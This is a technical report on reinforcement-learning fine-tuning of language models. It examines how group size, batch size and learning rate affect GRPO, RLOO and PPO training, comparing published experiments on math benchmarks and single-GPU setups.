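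With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AERO lowered the share of all-wrong prompts from 34% to 26%. It generated as many responses as GRPO but trained on fewer of them, about 4.6 per prompt instead of 16, which halved the total computation and cut the time per step from 34 minutes to 19 on two A10 GPUs. Its accuracy was 34.5%, compared with GRPO's 34.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

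Stopping at the first right answer makes hard prompts count for more than they do under RLOO. If the model needs 20 attempts to answer a prompt correctly, AERO keeps one right and one wrong answer, and the update weights them like a pair from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. The proof that RLOO is unbiased also no longer applies, because the number of responses depends on their rewards.

HORA, from Wang, Li and colleagues, also begins with 8 responses per prompt but assigns the rest of the budget by formula. If c of the 8 are right, it estimates the chance that the next response is right as (c + 1)/10. It then assigns the remaining responses one at a time, each to the prompt where the new response is most likely to be that prompt's first right answer of the second round.

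For a prompt with 8 right answers, the first extra response has a value of 0.90 and the third only 0.01, because one of the first two has almost certainly succeeded. For a prompt with no right answers, the values fall slowly, from 0.10 to 0.07. Most of the extra budget therefore goes to prompts that the model has failed so far. In the 7-billion-parameter run, these made up 15% of prompts and received 58% of the extra responses. On average, each got 104 extra responses and ended up with 3.6 right answers.

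Wang, Li and colleagues compared HORA with GRPO at the same total of 32 responses per prompt. On AIME 2025, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with HORA solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 63.3% for GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. Its accuracy on a single attempt was slightly lower, at 2.0% compared with 2.4%. With a total of 16 responses per prompt, models trained with either method solved 60.0% of the problems at least once.

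The benefit thus disappeared as the group size approached what a small GPU usually handles. With G = 8, HORA's first round would use the whole budget, and nobody has shown that a first round of 2 or 4 responses gives useful estimates.

*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses which prompt to sample next after every response. It computes the best choices before training and stores them in a table. The table grows so fast with the number of prompts that the method suits only small batches, such as the paper's example of 16 responses shared among 4 prompts.

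It raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH from 42.6% to 48.6% and improved on equal allocation in all 42 reported comparisons. However, the allocation rule was chosen from six candidates by its accuracy on the same test sets, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller.

### PPO and graded rewards

PPO can still get a gradient when all responses to a prompt have the same reward, because its baseline comes from the critic. If the critic predicts 0.1 for a prompt with four responses, each response gets an advantage of −0.1 when all four are wrong and 0.9 when all four are right.

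On hard prompts, the extra signal from wrong answers is small. Suppose the critic predicts the pass rate p exactly at every token. A wrong answer has probability 1 − p and advantage −p, and W is −∇p/(1 − p) on average, so wrong answers contribute p × ∇p to the average gradient and right answers contribute (1 − p) × ∇p. At a pass rate of 0.1, 90% of PPO's average gradient comes from right answers, and at 0.02, 98% does.

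A good critic can also distinguish between tokens. If its prediction drops from 0.5 to 0.05 where a response goes wrong, the tokens up to and including the mistake get an advantage of −0.5 and the later ones only −0.05. GRPO and RLOO can't get this information from an all-wrong group. But a poor critic also gives nonzero advantages, so their presence in a PPO run doesn't show that the model is learning anything useful.

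The same caution applies to graded rewards. A reward model's scores have many decimal places, so two different responses almost never tie exactly. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures where GRPO can learn by the share of prompts whose rewards vary at all. With graded rewards, this share would be close to 100% even with only two responses per prompt. As the previous section showed, GRPO would then train at full strength on tiny, possibly meaningless differences.

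Ties remain common when the reward takes only a few values, such as the number of tests a program passes. Adding points for format breaks some of these ties, but the model then learns only about format from an all-wrong group. *DAPO* avoids this by filtering groups on whether the answers are correct, so it discards an all-wrong group even when length penalties give the answers different rewards.

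## Does group size matter once the number of responses is fixed?

An experimenter who can generate 64 responses per update must still choose how many prompts to divide them among. Using more prompts covers more of the dataset, while using fewer gives each prompt a larger group and therefore a better baseline. Published results seem to conflict on which is better, partly because the experiments hold different quantities constant.

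### What a comparison can hold constant

Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, with 8 prompts per update and 8 responses per prompt, and the experimenter wants to know whether 2 responses per prompt would work as well. The table shows four ways to set up the second run.

| Run | Prompts per update (P) | Responses per update (B) | Updates | Total responses | Prompts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 | 8 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 8,000 |
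| Groups of 2, same B and updates | 32 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Groups of 2, same P and total | 8 | 16 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| Groups of 2, same P and updates | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Groups of 2, same B and passes over the data | 32 | 64 | 250 | 16,000 | 8,000 |

Keeping B and the number of updates the same comes closest to isolating the effect of group size. But the run with pairs draws each prompt four times as often, which could matter if the dataset is small.

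Keeping P and the total the same means each update uses a quarter as many responses and the run has four times as many updates, so this comparison tests batch size as well as group size. In the last two rows, the groups of 8 get four times as many responses over the run. If they perform better, the extra data alone may explain it.

### Why theory favors a middle value

Zhou and colleagues derive how the error of the gradient depends on P and G. In this report's notation, the mean squared error for one update is approximately

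c₁/P + c₂/(P × G) + c₃/(P × G²)

The constant c₁ measures how much the true gradients of different prompts differ from one another, which matters because a batch contains only a few prompts. The noise from sampling responses is c₂ when the baseline is perfect, and c₃ is the extra noise from having to estimate the baseline from the group. If B stays the same, P equals B/G, and the error becomes

(c₁ × G + c₂ + c₃/G) / B

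Larger groups increase the first term, because the batch then contains fewer prompts, and reduce the last term. The error is lowest at G = √(c₃/c₁). B does not appear in this formula, so the formula gives the same best group size for small and large batches. Zhou and colleagues show that the result also holds when the total number of responses over the run is fixed.

The approximation leaves out terms that matter for very small groups, which the variance factor G/(G − 1) from the section on advantages includes. Let ρ be the noise variance from a single response divided by the variance between prompts. With B fixed, the total noise is roughly proportional to G/(G − 1) + G/ρ. The table gives this sum for two illustrative values of ρ.

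| Group size G | Relative noise, ρ = 100 | Relative noise, ρ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.08 |
| 128 | 2.29 | 1.14 |

With ρ = 1,000, every group size from 8 to 128 gives noise within about 8% of the minimum. These differences are so small that finding the best size would take many runs. Groups of two are nearly twice as noisy as the best size, so they need almost twice as many responses per update for an equally accurate gradient.

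Zhou and colleagues checked the claim about the baseline by measuring gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions with three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With groups of 8, the error was close to that of a perfect baseline, and with groups of 32 it was almost the same.

It is less certain that a smaller gradient error produces a better trained model. The theory gives an upper limit on how far the model falls short of the best achievable reward, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter limit doesn't guarantee a better model. The theory also assumes that the prompts in each batch are newly drawn, whereas most runs go through a finite dataset several times.

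For PPO, the third term disappears if the critic is accurate. Then only the variance between prompts depends on G, so one response per prompt is the best use of a fixed B.

### Sweeps with the same number of responses per update

Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH with GRPO, using six group sizes and three values of B. The table shows the model's test accuracy in percent.

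| Responses per update (B) | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.8 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| 2,048 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 76.7 |
| 4,096 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean | 76.9 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.2 |

The best group size is 64 in the first two rows and 128 in the third, but each number comes from a single run. In the first row, accuracy drops by almost two points from G = 4 to G = 8 and then rises by more than two at G = 16. The formula allows only one peak, so this dip is more likely due to chance. Chance could then also explain why groups of 64 beat groups of 4 by an average of 0.9 points.

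A second sweep, on GSM8K, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,024 responses per update and five runs per group size. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from 300 to 800 updates, though groups of 16 nearly matched them at two of those checkpoints. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a much longer set of runs, reported in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt on an 8-billion-parameter model, adjusting the number of prompts to keep the batch at 768 responses. They fit an S-shaped curve to each run's pass rate on 1,000 held-out math problems and estimated the pass rate at which the curve levels off.

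These ceilings were 58.5% for groups of 8, 61.0% for groups of 16, 59.0% for groups of 24 and 59.5% for groups of 32. Khatri and colleagues estimated a margin of error of 2 points from three repeats of their standard recipe. The gap between groups of 8 and 16 is slightly larger than that, but groups of 24 and 32 also fell below 16, so the ceilings show no trend. The fitted curve for groups of 8 also approaches its ceiling faster, which narrows the gap in any finite run.

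The sweep uses the ScaleRL recipe, which divides advantages by the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of over each group. It therefore leaves out the extra weight that larger groups give to very hard and very easy prompts in ordinary GRPO.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, compared two group sizes in GRPO runs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One pair of runs used 1,024 responses per update, split into 128 groups of 8 or 64 groups of 16. The other pair used 2,048 responses, split into 256 groups of 8 or 128 groups of 16. Within each pair, accuracy on two years of AIME problems followed similar curves, and gradient norms were similar. Li and colleagues conclude that the batch size that matters in GRPO is the total number of responses per update, P × G, at least for these two group sizes.

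The variance factor is nearly the same for groups of 8 and 16, so a visible difference would have been surprising. The choice of prompts also helped the smaller groups. Li and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved, and their sampler favored pass rates near 0.5, where groups of 8 rarely have zero variance. They also counted only the responses left after discarding zero-variance groups. On prompts with a pass rate of 0.1, groups of 8 would need about 40% more generated responses than groups of 16 to fill the same batch.

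### Pairs against groups of 16

None of these sweeps includes G = 2, where the theory predicts a substantial loss. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared G = 2 with G = 16. Ahmadian and colleagues had already run RLOO with groups of 2 in 2024, but groups that small had become unusual in GRPO.

Wu and colleagues argue that a group needs only one right and one wrong answer, because the update moves the model toward the right answers and away from the wrong ones. They compare GRPO to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on ready-made pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In their view, additional responses to the same prompt only average out noise, and responses to other prompts in the batch can do that as well.

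The proof of the last point assumes that each response contributes independently to the gradient, so it omits the noise from a baseline computed from a single response. By the variance factor, pairs have about 1.9 times the sampling noise of groups of 16 at the same B. Using pairs also allows more prompts, which offsets part of this increase.

The experiments used two Qwen2.5-Math models and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training data were MATH and a subset of DAPO's math problems. The accuracies in the table are means over five math benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

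| Model and training data | Before training | G = 2 | G = 16 | Hours, G = 2 | Hours, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO problems | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO problems | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

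Groups of 16 did better than pairs in four of the five comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Wu and colleagues report that pairs reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 in 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes accuracy the models already had before training. Pairs achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 show in the table.

The run with pairs was faster because it generated one-eighth as many responses, not because of the group size itself. Both runs used 512 responses per update, either 256 groups of 2 or 32 groups of 16, and both went through about 7,500 problems ten times. The run with groups of 16 therefore generated 1.2 million responses over about 2,340 updates, while the run with pairs generated 150,000 over about 290. This is the setup in the last row of the first table.

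We might expect pairs to do far worse with so much less data, so the result is evidence against a large penalty for G = 2. But Wu and colleagues also used a learning rate eight times as high for the pairs. They justify this by the larger batch, although it had more prompts but the same number of responses. With one-eighth as many updates, each eight times as large, training on pairs could move the model about as far in total.

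The experiment did not include a run with groups of 16 at the higher learning rate that stopped after 150,000 responses. If such a run also achieved 94% of the improvement, it would show that the last 1,050,000 responses added little, whatever the group size. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 without dividing by σ, again with equal passes over the data. Training reward rose with the total number of responses, which is consistent with an effect of data volume.

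Wu and colleagues also report comparable results for pairs on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams. In a longer run on MATH, pairs with dynamic sampling reached higher accuracy than groups of 16 in less time.

### A fixed budget for the whole run

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed total of P × G × M responses, where M is the number of updates. Its experiments varied P from 32 to 1,024 and G from 8 to 2,048, and used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours.

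The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two sets of math problems. In the easy set, the untrained model had a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.6 on each problem over 16 attempts. In the hard set, it solved each problem at most once in 16 attempts.

With P fixed at 32, small groups improved the model quickly but leveled off early, and larger groups overtook them as the budget grew. The best group size rose with the budget up to 512 on the easy set, where groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard set, the best size leveled off below 512, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy.

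With P fixed, however, increasing G from 8 to 512 also increases B from 256 to 16,384 and allows only 1/64 as many updates. The result may therefore reflect batch size as much as group size. Cheng and colleagues saw the same trend with PPO, which has no group baseline, so better baselines can't fully explain it.

They also ran a cleaner comparison with B fixed, for example at 8,192 responses. On the easy set, many prompts with few responses each worked best in short runs, and larger groups in long ones. On the hard set, the best group size rose and fell irregularly as runs got longer.

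Repeated passes over the data may explain part of the trend on the easy set, which has about 6,000 problems. At B = 8,192, groups of 8 allow 1,024 prompts per update, so 100 updates make 17 passes over the dataset. Groups of 512 allow only 16 prompts per update, so 100 updates cover about a quarter of the dataset. Cheng and colleagues attribute the poor results of long runs with very many prompts per update (large P) to overfitting from these repeated passes. When they cut the training set to 500 problems, runs with groups of 512 also overfit, and the best group size leveled off at 256.

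A few extra passes over the training problems seem harmless. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how often the model saw each problem. Up to 25 repetitions made no significant difference to final accuracy, but 100 caused overfitting. The example run with 32 pairs per update would make only about four passes over MATH's 7,500 problems in 1,000 updates, so an experimenter on one GPU would rarely need larger groups to avoid repetition.

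Cheng and colleagues offer a second explanation, which they call interference: an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. By the end of training on the easy set, the model almost never solved some problems that it had originally solved 30–60% of the time. At equal compute, pass rates were more even across problems with groups of 128 than with groups of 8.

Larger groups helped in different ways on the easy and hard problem sets. Cheng and colleagues sampled four answers to each validation problem and counted how often all four were right and how often at least one was. On the easy set, getting all four right took larger groups than getting at least one right. The reverse was true on the hard set, where larger groups mainly helped the model solve problems it had previously failed.

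### Why the best group size ranges from 2 to 512

Much of the disagreement comes from the different ranges of G that the studies tested. Khatri and colleagues and Li and colleagues compared sizes from 8 to 32, where the relative noise changes little, and found little difference. Wu and colleagues compared 2 with 16 and found that pairs did slightly worse. Only Cheng and colleagues found that groups in the hundreds did best, in long runs with thousands of responses per update.

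The effect of the budget is harder to reconcile with the theory. The best group size doesn't depend on the budget in the formula by Zhou and colleagues, but Cheng and colleagues found that it rises with the budget. The formula leaves out repeated passes over the data, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the limited number of prompts is why their own best group size shifted from 64 to 128 at the largest batch. The formula's constants also describe the worst case over all possible versions of the model, whereas the noise in a real run changes as pass rates rise.

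Pass rates also affect how much G matters. On the easy set, Cheng and colleagues found that changing G moved the validation reward over a range of 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for P. On the hard set the ranges were closer, at 3.1% for G and 2.2% for P.

These main experiments all used at least 256 responses per update, far more than the 12 to 72 in the small runs described earlier. Neither finding about very large groups can apply to an update of 16 responses, where the only options are 8 pairs, 4 groups of 4, 2 groups of 8 or a single group of 16.

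How the 16 responses are split into groups barely changes the risk that an update has no reward gradient. At a pass rate of 0.1, the risk is 20% for 8 pairs and 19% for each of the other splits, because it depends almost entirely on whether any of the 16 responses is right. Based on the relative noise in the earlier table, going from pairs to groups of 4 removes about a third of the noise variance, and going from 4 to 8 removes 11–14% of what remains. Groups of 4 or 8 therefore look reasonable, though this rests on the formula and not on experiments at that scale.

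### Are two responses enough on hard prompts?

At a pass rate of 0.05, about 90% of response pairs have zero reward variance. Wu and colleagues reply that the total number of attempts matters more than the number per update. If the pass rate stays at 0.05, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one right answer, whether the model makes them in one update or in eight updates of two. If the pass rate rises between updates, spreading the attempts out gives a higher chance.

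This argument requires the same total number of responses per prompt, but over ten passes of their experiment, each prompt got 20 responses with pairs and 160 with groups of 16. If a prompt's pass rate stayed at 0.02, the chance of getting at least one correct response would be 33% with pairs and 96% with groups of 16.

For the same total number of responses, pairs yield as many right answers on average as larger groups, but the resulting gradient is noisier. In RLOO, a single right answer has an advantage of 1 whether it is in a pair or a group of 16. The wrong answer in the pair has an advantage of −1, while each of the 15 wrong answers in the larger group has −1/15. The pair's gradient therefore includes all the random peculiarities of one wrong answer, whereas the larger group's gradient averages them over 15. This causes the factor of 1.9 in sampling noise, which is about the same on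 prompts of medium difficulty.

For RLOO, then, a low pass rate doesn't make pairs much worse relative to larger groups. In GRPO, pairs also lose the extra weight that dividing by σ gives hard prompts, but this matters only if the experimenter wants that weighting.

Wu and colleagues assume that the pass rate never falls below its starting value. This is a weaker point in their argument, because the interference that Cheng and colleagues observed violates the assumption for some prompts. Suppose a prompt's pass rate starts at 0.05 and drops to 0.01 after two visits because updates on other prompts have changed the model. Eight visits of two responses each would have a 28% chance of producing at least one correct answer, compared with 56% for 16 responses at the start. If the pass rate rose to 0.15 after two visits instead, the chance would be 88%.

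In the experiments on hard prompts, the better group size depended on the metric. At equal compute, groups of 128 left fewer training problems in the hard set completely unsolved than groups of 8 did. For average accuracy, though, Cheng and colleagues recommend smaller groups on hard problems than on easy ones. Large groups use much of the budget on problems the model keeps failing, while smaller groups allow more updates on problems it has begun to solve. On problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times in a row, training with larger groups helped the model solve more of them at least once but lowered its average accuracy.

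The smallest group in those experiments was 8, so they don't show how pairs perform. Wu and colleagues did test pairs, but they don't report the pass rates of their training problems. Using pairs hurt both Qwen models more on the DAPO problems than on MATH, which would be consistent with pairs doing worse on harder data.

Their results on AIME 2025 are inconsistent. When the models were trained on MATH with pairs instead of groups of 16, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was 9.6 percentage points lower for the distilled DeepSeek model and 4.6 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so these gaps are about three problems and one problem, respectively.

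## What happens when the whole batch shrinks?

On one GPU, the number of responses per update (B) often drops from a thousand or more to a few dozen, however the experimenter divides them between prompts and samples per prompt. This makes each gradient noisier, but the same total number of responses allows more updates. Whether the model ends up worse depends largely on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

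### Gradient noise and the critical batch

Let g be the gradient that an unlimited number of responses would give. Let S be the noise variance of the gradient from a single response, added up over all the weights. Averaging B independent responses reduces the noise variance to S/B, so cutting B from 1,024 to 64 makes the variance 16 times as large and the typical noise four times as large. The noise scale compares this noise with the signal:

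noise scale = S / |g|²

When B equals the noise scale, the noise is as large as the signal. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with GRPO and found a noise scale above 60,000 responses at every checkpoint after the first few updates. At a noise scale of 60,000, the noise variance is about 940 times the squared signal at B = 64 and 59 times at B = 1,024. Even the update from the larger batch is therefore mostly noise. The model still improves because the noise in successive updates partly cancels while the signal adds up.

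The critical batch is the size beyond which larger batches bring sharply diminishing returns. In a model that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, and which Li, Wang and colleagues use, the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy is

updates = minimum × (1 + critical batch / B)

Multiplying the number of updates by B gives the number of responses, which is proportional to B + critical batch. In the table, 1 stands for the smallest possible number of updates or responses.

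| B relative to the critical batch | Updates needed | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 17 | 1.06 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

In this model, small batches need many updates but waste almost no responses, provided the experimenter tunes the learning rate for each batch size.

A fair comparison is therefore between 1,600 updates with B = 64 and 100 updates with B = 1,024. With equal updates, the larger-batch run would use 16 times as much data.

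### The learning rate for a cut from 1,024 to 64

AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. When noise dominates, this typical size grows as 1/√B. A smaller batch therefore doesn't make the steps longer, but less of each step goes in the right direction. The square-root rule makes up for this by changing the learning rate η in proportion to the square root of the batch size:

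η(64) = η(1,024) × √(64/1,024) = η(1,024) / 4

When B falls from 1,024 to 64, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The run with B = 64 makes 16 updates for every one at B = 1,024, and each moves the model 1/16 as far along the true gradient, so the total movement along that gradient is the same. The random part of each update is a quarter as long. Sixteen updates in random directions typically add up to four times the length of one, so the random movement per response is also unchanged.

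If the experimenter left the learning rate at 1 × 10⁻⁶, the model would move four times as far for the same number of responses. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, a rule meant for plain gradient descent, would lower it to 6.25 × 10⁻⁸, and the model would move only a quarter as far.

Settings specified as a number of updates need converting too. Khatri and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first 100 updates. Those updates cover 76,800 responses at their usual batch size of 768, but only 6,400 at B = 64.

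The lower learning rate also makes the 4-byte master copy of the weights more important, because rounding to 2 bytes loses more of the updates when they are smaller. With LoRA, only the small trained matrices need to be stored at 4 bytes.

### Similar learning curves from 512 to 8,192 responses

Li, Wang and colleagues tested the square-root rule with GRPO on the same Qwen3 model they used in their group-size comparison. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. They kept the group size at 8, varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, and made one update per rollout batch. The training set had 4,853 math problems. The table shows what each run needed to reach 77% accuracy on two years of AIME problems.

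| Prompts (P) | Responses (B) | Learning rate, × 10⁻⁶ | Updates | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1.00 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 2.00 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 4.00 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
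| 256, learning rate unchanged | 2,048 | 1.00 | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

The learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts stayed close together when plotted against the number of responses. The two largest batches fell behind and needed 60% more responses than the run with 128 prompts.

The four identical figures of 123,000 are approximate because accuracy was measured at wide intervals. The run with 256 prompts was at 76.7% after 123,000 responses, just short of the target, and may have needed up to a third more to reach it. As in the group-size comparison, the counts leave out discarded zero-variance groups.

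Gradient lengths also suggest that the noise scale is far above any single-GPU batch. Up to 1,024 prompts, the typical length fell almost in proportion to 1/√B, as expected when noise dominates. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied it by 0.82, rather than the 0.71 expected from noise alone. If signal explains the difference, the noise scale was roughly 30,000 responses. This is a rough estimate from two runs with different learning rates.

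The last row of the table shows a run with the batch doubled from 128 to 256 prompts and the learning rate unchanged. It needed 67% more responses than the run with 128 prompts, but because of the spacing of the measurements, the true increase could be anywhere between 50% and 67%. It also took the most hours, although it generated responses faster than the reference run.

Cutting the batch without lowering the learning rate is the opposite mistake, because it leaves the learning rate too high. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and the harm may differ, since a learning rate that is too high can make the model collapse, while one that is too low mainly slows training.

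### The PPO sweep and its critic

Li, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with PPO, using one response per prompt and batches of 256 to 4,096 responses. The model and the critic were both internal Tencent models with 3 billion active parameters. They trained on 13,405 math, science and logic problems, again with square-root scaling, and set the critic's learning rate to ten times the model's. The curves roughly matched for batches of 256 to 2,048, but the run with 4,096 deviated.

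Each run began with 30 updates of the critic alone, which used 7,680 responses at the smallest batch size and 122,880 at the largest. The small-batch runs kept up even though their critics had far less training at the start. The comparison doesn't count these initial responses, and the small batches would look better if it did.

As the batch grew, the norm of the model's gradient shrank, as expected, but the norm of the critic's gradient stayed about the same and fluctuated much more. One possible reason is that the critic has to keep adjusting its predictions as the model changes. This would give its gradient a large systematic part, which averaging over more responses doesn't shrink. If so, a small batch would hurt the critic less than the model. But this doesn't explain the fluctuations, and Li, Wang and colleagues leave the critic's critical batch size to future work.

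### Why small batches waste hardware

The run with 64 prompts used fewer responses than the one with 128 but took 1.7 hours longer, because a GPU generates text inefficiently when it has few responses to work on.

The GPU reads all the model's weights from memory each time it adds a token to every response, whether it is generating 2 responses or 200. At small batch sizes, this reading takes most of the generation time, so additional responses add little time. The backward pass already processes many tokens at once, so its time grows in proportion to the batch size.

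| Change in responses per update | Responses | Time to collect them | Responses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 256 to 1,024 | × 4 | × 1.74 | × 2.29 |
| GRPO, 1,024 to 2,048 | × 2 | × 1.53 | × 1.31 |
| GRPO, 1,024 to 4,096 | × 4 | × 2.93 | × 1.36 |

In the PPO runs, collecting responses took 39 seconds for the smaller batch and 68 seconds for the larger one. In GRPO, most of the gain came from the first doubling. Updating the model took 101 seconds with 128 prompts and 209 seconds with 256, so the larger batch saved no update time per prompt.

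These measurements come from software that keeps generating while it trains, on hardware much larger than one consumer card. The earlier example of Qwen3-1.7B on a 24 GB card gives a rough idea of what happens on a single GPU. The weights take up 3.4 GB and the cache for each full-length response takes up 0.15 GB, so for each new token the GPU reads about 4.0 GB with 4 responses and 7.0 GB with 24. If reading memory is the bottleneck, generating six times as many responses takes only about 1.7 times as long.

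With LoRA, vLLM had room for about 25 responses at once in that example. Increasing B from 4 to 24 would therefore save a lot of generation time per response, but going from 24 to 1,024 would save much less because the extra responses have to wait in a queue. The queued responses would still keep the GPU busy while the last few long responses finish, which matters when lengths vary widely. A single GPU may therefore reach most of its generation speed with a batch far smaller than those large laboratories use.

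### Several updates per rollout batch

In the GRPO and PPO sweeps, each rollout batch was used for one update. Li, Quan and colleagues studied the common alternative of splitting each batch into eight parts, with one update per part. They used rollout batches of 512, 1,536, 4,096 and 8,192 responses, which gave 64, 192, 512 and 1,024 responses per update. They scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule and ran most experiments for 98,304 responses.

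Larger batches learned more slowly per response, especially at high learning rates. The table compares rollout batches of 512 and 4,096.

| Learning rate at 512 | Extra responses that 4,096 needed to reach 15% accuracy | Estimated critical rollout batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 40% | 9,300 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72% | 4,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 134% | 1,900 |

The explanation in *Two Clocks* is that the square-root rule keeps the total movement per response the same but divides it into fewer, longer steps. The gradient is accurate only near the current weights. On a curved loss, a long step continues in a direction that is no longer the best one, while several short steps can adjust along the way. For an update of b responses, the progress per response is approximately

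r(b) = r₀ − c × b

where r₀ is the progress per response with very small batches. The loss from curvature, c, grows with the square of the learning rate at a given batch size. The critical batch therefore falls as the learning rate rises. In the experiments it was far below the noise scale, which sets the critical batch only when the learning rate is tuned separately for each batch size.

Larger batches were also slower with one update per rollout batch. Batches of 4,096 responses needed 20–45% more data than batches of 512 to reach the same accuracy. This conflicts somewhat with the closely matching curves on the 30-billion-parameter model. Part of the difference may come from measuring the gap in data rather than in accuracy. The 4,096 run was about 2 percentage points behind on average, which would look small on a graph but can take many responses to close when the learning curve is nearly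 flat. The models and training problems also differed.

Li, Quan and colleagues then removed the clipping of probability ratios. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the smallest batch, the 512 run broke down after 648 updates and the 4,096 runs after 56 to 80. Counted in responses, the difference nearly disappeared, because all of them failed after about 30,000 to 50,000. The proposed law is

responses before failure = C × √b / η

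where b is the number of responses per update and C depends on the model. Under the square-root rule, √b/η is constant, so the batch size has no effect on the failure point. The law came within a factor of 1.5 for 14 of the 18 unclipped runs that failed. Individual runs are much less predictable. With the same settings, one run failed at 33,000 responses and another was still stable at 147,000.

Clipping delayed failure by a factor of about two for the small batch and four for the large one, whose longer steps reach the clipping limit more often. With clipping on, the runs with a batch size of 4,096 lasted the full 98,304 responses at all three learning rates. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, one of the two small-batch runs collapsed late and finished at 4.8% accuracy, while the other finished at 22.9%.

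Suppose an experimenter cuts the rollout batch from 4,096 to 512 responses, keeps eight updates per batch and divides the learning rate by √8, or about 2.8. At the middle learning rate in the table, the model should reach 15% accuracy with about 40% fewer responses. But clipping protects the model less, so a long run is more likely to collapse. If the learning rate stays the same, the law predicts failure after about a third as many responses.

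Most single-GPU runs probably end too early for this to matter. With the fitted value of C, 16 responses per update and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the predicted failure point is about 176,000 responses, while a run of 1,000 updates uses only 16,000. The prediction may not be accurate for other models, since the general-purpose version of the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was stable only at learning rates about ten times lower.

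The number of updates per rollout batch may also need to decrease. Splitting 64 responses into eight updates leaves 8 in each, which is one group when G = 8. One update on all 64 is less noisy and uses only responses from the current model.

An experimenter can also change the batch size during training. Li, Quan and colleagues began with rollout batches of 512 and switched to 4,096 or 8,192 after about 25,000 responses. These runs did nearly as well as runs with the best fixed batch size, 1,536, and much better than runs that used the large batches throughout. On one GPU, accumulating gradients and generating responses in rounds would allow the same switch without more memory.

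### Two studies where small batches ended lower

Khatri and colleagues compared batches of 512, 768 and 2,048 responses in very long runs of their ScaleRL recipe. The table gives the ceiling of each fitted curve, as in their test of group sizes, and its midpoint, which is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total improvement.

| Responses per update | Estimated ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
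|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60.5% | 2,800 |
| 768 | 61.0% | 2,500 |
| 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,900 |

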